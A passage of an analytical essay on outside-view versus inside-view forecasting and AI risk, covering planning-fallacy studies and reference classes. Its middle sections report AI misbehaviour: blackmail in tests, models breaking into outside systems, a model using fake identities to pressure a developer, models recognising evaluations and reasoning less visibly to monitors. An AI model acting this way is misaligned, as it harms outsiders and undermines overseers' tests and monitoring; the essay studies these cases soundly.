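The form of this argument is good. It compares two possible hidden causes by asking what each would lead us to observe, which is what the Epistemologist wants people to do. The reviewer on LessWrong who defended the essay from comparison with the Spokesperson thought that a lecture about hidden causes would be no answer to it, and suggested two better ones:

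- An alien that wanted to persuade or threaten people would use human language to do it, so the theory of alien drives does not predict behaviour that looks completely alien.
- Some of what models do *is* strange. Two copies of Claude left to talk to each other have drifted into mystical expressions of bliss, and odd strings of text can make a model behave in ways no person would. The reviewer also mentioned the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite character.

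Barnett and colleagues had already dismissed the odd strings, because they see no reason to think superintelligent AIs will work in environments where such inputs are chosen to confuse them. The first answer is harder to dismiss, because a language model learns from human writing and its lapses would tend to look human whatever caused them.

The blackmail experiments give a more detailed picture than either theory. Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. Bad behaviour was more common when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, and less common after they trained the model on stories about decent AIs. The behaviour has a human source, since people wrote the science fiction, but imitating a fictional villain isn't quite a human drive. Anthropic's "The persona selection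 model" offers a theory of why present training tends to produce humanlike AIs. For present models, the evidence favours Barnett and colleagues over a strong version of the alien theory, but it is a much weaker guide to models that learn mainly by some other method.

Human drives would not make a superintelligence safe either. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called the alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, just by wanting things that other people don't. Barnett and colleagues say that if we would accept superintelligent humans, we should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them. But whether we would accept a superintelligent human depends on who it is, as their own example of Hitler shows.

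At one point the essay comes close to the Spokesperson's argument. Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day and that we "rarely, if ever" catch a model plotting to kill everyone, though Yudkowsky's theory "would most naturally predict" it. But by the Listener's account, we wouldn't catch a model plotting in the first stage, when models are too simple to plot, or in the fourth, when they hide it. Barnett and colleagues anticipate this reply. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, they say, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence of murderous intent.

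The cookie example is a good answer to anyone who treats the mere possibility of a plot as a reason to believe in one. But we trust the coworker because of long experience with coworkers, very few of whom poison anybody, and not because the cookies look harmless. We have no such experience with superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because it has been repeatedly trained to seem friendly, whereas nobody trained the coworker to seem generous.

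### Learning from mistakes

Barnett and colleagues also deny that anyone has to get superintelligence right the first time. Engineers made cars and planes safer by fixing faults found in use. AI models will pass through a long middle range in which, like Microsoft today, they can resist some attempts at control but cannot take over the world, and people can correct them during that time. OpenAI's models became far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anyone discovering a general solution.

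Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas must work on AI that is strong enough to do so. Soares had made a similar point in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, writing that people would have to rely on a theory working at the first high-stakes attempt for some parts of the design. Gradual progress helps only if faults stay visible throughout. If models learn to hide their aims long before they could win a conflict, engineers will have many chances in between to correct mistakes but few signs of which mistakes to correct.

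Anthropic took up this problem in "Core Views on AI Safety", the 2023 statement that one of Yudkowsky's readers found while searching for a real-life Spokesperson. The company described its approach as empirical. One of its reasons was that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so that researchers would need such systems in order to study them. It also warned that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful AI existed. The Spokesperson uses "empiricism" to mean that nobody should expect anything new, whereas Anthropic wanted to observe more because it did expect something new. (Its policy has an obvious cost, since somebody must build the systems that may be dangerous.)

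### Break-ins, and models that recognise tests

By 2026, anyone predicting good behaviour in later systems from the record so far had to explain some exceptions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during four security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards for the tests. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

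Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. Their belief that the setting was a simulation explains only part of their conduct. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

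This is strong evidence against inferring how a model will act in one kind of task from how it behaves in another. It gives little support to the theory that the models are secretly hostile. The models acted openly, which counts slightly against that theory, though a scheming model that believed it was in a simulation would have had less reason to hide. The incidents best fit a third explanation, that models sometimes pursue an assigned task recklessly and give too little weight to the harm.

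A separate case supports the same conclusion but is more troubling. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had sanctioned in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the tests, had deliberately allowed internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model used false identities to pressure a real developer, so it was willing to deceive outsiders to complete its task. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. The Epistemologist raises the same problem about Bankman, whose good conduct could also have either of two hidden causes.

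Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the dispute is hard to settle from test scores. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains that it had become much better at recognising tests. Its training on near-copies of the blackmail test may also have contributed. Recognising a test isn't scheming, because a model may simply have learned that a certain kind of scenario calls for a certain kind of answer, but a stage-four model would need that ability. The finding makes a perfect score much weaker evidence and gives little indication of what the model would do unobserved.

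Researchers can look for evidence outside a model's answers, as Markopolos did when he checked the options market instead of Madoff's statements. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, describes how Lindsey's team, auditing Sonnet 4.5 before its release, altered the model's internal activity to counteract its awareness of being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into readable text. When they applied it to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

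Such tools matter more as models improve. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model yet, but that it sometimes took concerning actions to get past obstacles and that its skill with software made it better at working around restrictions. So a model can misbehave less often than its predecessors and still do more damage when it does. Lindsey adds that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A clean transcript is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour when it comes from one of these newer models.

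## Holiday shopping: when a forecast from past cases can be trusted

Near the end of the dialogue, the Epistemologist says that good reasoning rarely requires anyone to stop thinking about a step in an argument. The Heckler objects, asking whether the "outside view" shows that people sometimes do better when told to shut up and stop trying to think. This is a better objection than anything the Spokesperson says, because psychologists have found tasks on which people forecast worse when they think harder about the details.

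Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo contrasted two ways of forecasting in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone who takes the inside view works from a plan or scenario for the case at hand. Someone who takes the outside view asks how similar cases turned out and sets aside what is special about this one. They found that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

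The Spokesperson could say that he takes the outside view of Bankman, since he consults past results and refuses to analyse the fund. The Epistemologist therefore has to explain why the outside view works for some forecasts but not for the Spokesperson's.

### Predicting when one will finish

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then. Students also underestimated smaller tasks. School projects took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and chores such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days instead of 5.0.

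In another study, researchers recorded students thinking aloud while they made predictions. Plans for the task took up 71 percent of their thoughts, and past experiences only 7 percent. Most of the students could remember missing a date they had set themselves, but they tended to blame temporary circumstances that had little to do with the next task.

Buehler and colleagues then tested whether thinking about the past would improve predictions. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and divided them into three groups. One group predicted a finishing time without any prompting. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

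| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference until the students connected it to the new task, and then their optimism disappeared. But their individual predictions were no more accurate, because they were now as likely to guess too late as too early. Copying their record would have worked badly, because they said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, and they finished this assignment almost four days before it.

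The holiday-shopping experiment in Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Planning Fallacy* supports the Heckler more directly. Researchers asked one group to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning made the forecast worse without speeding up the shopping.

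In Yudkowsky's account, neither group based a forecast on previous years, so the experiment shows a fault in the inside view but doesn't test the alternative. He also describes a study of Japanese students that comes closer to testing it. The students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

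### The two conditions

The Epistemologist accepts that the outside view can work but says it is harder to use than people think. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, people may congratulate themselves on taking it only if two conditions hold:

1. There is only one defensible choice of reference class, the set of past cases with which they group the new one.
2. The new case is as similar to the past cases as those cases are to one another.

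Shopping meets both conditions well. The natural class is the same person's shopping in previous years, and a neighbour's shopping or the same person's tax returns would be hard to defend as alternatives. This year's list is different and December may be busier, but earlier years varied in the same ways. A stranger given the shopper's undated descriptions of each year could not pick out this year's.

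Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, and people can make forecasts about them without knowing how the process works. Suppose the shopper has records for the past nine years. Each of the ten years, including this one, is equally likely to have the latest finish, so this year's has a 10 percent chance of being the latest.

The students' computer assignment fits less well. They did it for credit as participants in a study, and it probably differed from their ordinary coursework more than those assignments differed from each other. That may be why their usual habits gave too pessimistic a forecast. Bankman's next payment fits worse still, because each round of a Ponzi scheme needs more new money than the last, and the investors cannot see whether he is running one.

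### Which class does Bankman belong in?

A commenter on the dialogue, Said Achmiz, thought one paragraph could refute the Spokesperson by his own reasoning. People who offer deals that seem very lucrative have usually been scammers, so if the future resembles the past, Bankman is probably a scammer too. Achmiz added that people should treat such offers the same way in real life, unless they have time to investigate each one carefully.

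A critic replied that Achmiz had done some theoretical work without mentioning it. The Spokesperson groups Bankman's next payment with his earlier payments, while Achmiz groups Bankman with other people who make such offers, and the observations alone don't determine which grouping to use. Achmiz answered that the choice is usually easy and takes "naught but common sense". He allowed that it might involve theory in a technical sense, but said nobody needs to talk about the theory.

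Another commenter, Martin Randall, agreed with the critic that someone has to decide how much weight to give the histories of the company, Bankman, the stock market and lucrative deals. But he thought the Spokesperson had already lost the argument, because a rule of simply extending past records contradicts itself if one record implies that Bankman will pay and another implies that he won't.

Randall is right about the rule, but finding a rival class does not show which forecast is correct. A commenter showed this with an argument labelled as trolling, which applied Achmiz's reasoning to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The commenter noted that the index has returned about 8 percent a year for thirty years, but that lucrative ideas are rare, cheats are common, and even banks, which promise much less, often fail. The mock conclusion was that the stock market is probably a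 scam, and that the only safe investment is gold buried in the backyard, or Bitcoin.

Achmiz replied that he had made no claim about where people should put their money. He hadn't, but that doesn't explain why the index belongs in a different class from Bankman's fund. A good explanation would be that the companies in the index sell real products and publish audited accounts, and that their shares sometimes lose a lot of value, as risky investments do. Most people would quickly think of something like this, so Achmiz is right that the choice is easy, but it is easy because they already know a good deal about how businesses and frauds work. That knowledge is what the critic meant by theory.

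An investor can also use both records. The history of similar offers gives the starting odds that Bankman's fund is a Ponzi scheme, and the investor then adjusts those odds based on his payments. Deciding how much to adjust them requires the inside view.

### Candidate classes for AI

Someone asked Achmiz what his reasoning implied about people who prophesy doom. He answered that such people generally have a poor record, so we should expect an unknown prophet to be very wrong. Most of them had predicted a religious doom, however, and he thought people who predicted doom from technology had done better. His example was the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods. He concluded that there was "probably something to" the warnings about technology. By narrowing the class, he had reversed the forecast. (The Luddites were not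 predicting the end of humanity, so their record is a weak guide to whether AI will cause it.)

Forecasters could group superintelligence with at least five sets of past cases, and each leads to a different expectation.

| Reference class | What happened in past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI models | Most behaved well; some caused limited harm | Mostly good behaviour, with some accidents |
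| New technologies | Many killed people, but humanity survived them all | Serious harm that people can contain |
| Predictions of imminent humanlike AI | Early ones were far too soon | Superintelligence arrives later than people say |
| Predictions of the end of the world | All failed | No catastrophe |
| Less capable groups meeting more capable ones | The weaker side often lost its land or died out | Humans lose control, and perhaps their lives |

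With five plausible candidates, the first condition is already hard to meet. The second raises a different problem in each class. If the next leading AI model were exchangeable with the previous nine, it would have a 10 percent chance of being the most capable of the ten. In practice it will almost certainly be the most capable, because its developers are trying to surpass the others, and greater capability is what people worry about.

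New technologies vary so much that superintelligence might be no more different from vaccines and dynamite than they are from each other. But such a varied class gives only a vague forecast, and someone can always defend a narrower class, such as technologies that pursue their own goals.

Predictions of imminent AI go back at least to 1965, when the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. His mistake is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be safe. The perfect failure rate of doomsday predictions is flawed evidence, because anyone alive to check will always find that every prediction of human extinction has failed.

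Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, and colonisers destroyed many Indigenous societies. But the groups in those encounters had evolved or grown up separately and wanted the same land, and the weaker side had not built the stronger one in any of them. Arguing either way about whether that difference matters means going back to the inside view.

In their 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast extinction caused by AI with risks that can be estimated. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of many similar accidents. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from either whether people will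 build superintelligence or lose control of it. They don't think theory can make up for the lack of similar cases, because nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the well-tested physics that astronomers use to calculate the risk of an asteroid strike.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, past cases can't justify a forecast of a 20 percent chance of extinction, or a forecast of a tenth of a percent made because nothing like it has ever happened. They use the point mainly to argue that governments shouldn't adopt burdensome restrictions because of such estimates, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That preference is sensible, but a government that rejects restrictions is also taking a risk of unknown size, and the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't make rejecting them the cautious choice.

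### An argument that began in 2008

Yudkowsky had been having this dispute for sixteen years when he wrote the dialogue. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson forecast the effects of advanced machine intelligence from the two major accelerations in economic history, the arrivals of farming and of industry. If the next one followed the same pattern, the world economy would soon double in weeks or months instead of years. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases, works when the new case has much the same causes as the old ones, and that a mind able to improve its own design would not be such a case. For new kinds of events he recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning from causes to rough qualitative predictions without exact dates.

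Two years later, a LessWrong contributor grouped the expectation of superintelligence with other beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which had failed. In "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter" (2010), Yudkowsky objected to people who named a class of past cases and then treated the discussion as over. In 2024 he made the same complaint about people who appeal to "Empiricism!"

By then the AI researcher Richard Ngo had challenged the inside view too. In conversations published in 2021, he pressed Yudkowsky on what the theory behind his forecasts had correctly predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought that some theories are so fundamental that people who understand them can confidently apply them to unfamiliar cases. Ngo's question was fair, because one's own model can be unreliable even if every reference class is flawed, and people who feel certain of a sweeping theory have often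 been wrong.

Also in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, proposed in "Taboo 'Outside View'" that people stop using the phrase. He found that they applied it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. The experiments on completion times support forecasting from a reference class, but not all those other habits. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using so that others could judge it.

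### Are the conditions too strict?

Few forecasts outside a laboratory meet both conditions, and some that fail them are still useful. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes writing a school course on decision making with some colleagues. They expected to need about two years, but the work took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them, Seymour Fox, recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

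Kahneman calls the accuracy of this forecast a fluke. He claims only that a properly chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster can then adjust for the particular case. Fox, for instance, judged the team slightly weaker than the others. The comparison probably would not have met Yudkowsky's conditions, since someone could have argued for using textbooks or academic committees as the class instead. It was still much better than the team's own plan.

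Planners use the same method for large projects. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the Project Management Institute, describes the steps: collect similar projects, find the distribution of their results, and compare the new project with it. If half of past railways cost at least 40 percent more than planned, a railway with a budget of £100 million has an even chance of costing £140 million or more. According to Jason Collins's *The outside view*, planners used a database built by the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg in this way for the Edinburgh tram and for Crossrail, a railway under London. Both projects still finished years late and far over budget. Two failures are too few to discredit a probabilistic method, but they suggest that large errors are possible even with a good reference class.

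The conditions are therefore too strict for deciding whether to consult past cases at all. They make more sense for deciding when past cases can settle a question without further argument, which is how the Epistemologist uses them against the Heckler. For everything else, one commenter under the dialogue suggested speaking of "an outside view, or multiple outside views". The writer Luke Muehlhauser had given similar advice in 2013, recommending that forecasters combine several models and then adjust the result. With AI, the combined figure would depend heavily on which classes of past cases a forecaster included and how much each one counted. The exercise would still be worthwhile, because anyone who saw how far apart the five forecasts were would find it hard to stay very confident in one of them.

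Forecasts of AI progress offer a rough test of the methods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) predicted when AI would reach certain benchmarks. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more. Their median forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar things have happened before, so their larger error suggests that this approach works poorly when a field is speeding up and that detailed knowledge of the field helps.

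However, the groups differed in more than their methods. People who expect fast progress in AI may be more likely to make a career of it, and that bias would have happened to push the experts' forecasts in the right direction. The benchmarks also depended on the same few years of research. If progress had stalled after 2022, the superforecasters would have looked like the better forecasters, so the results on several benchmarks are closer to a single trial.
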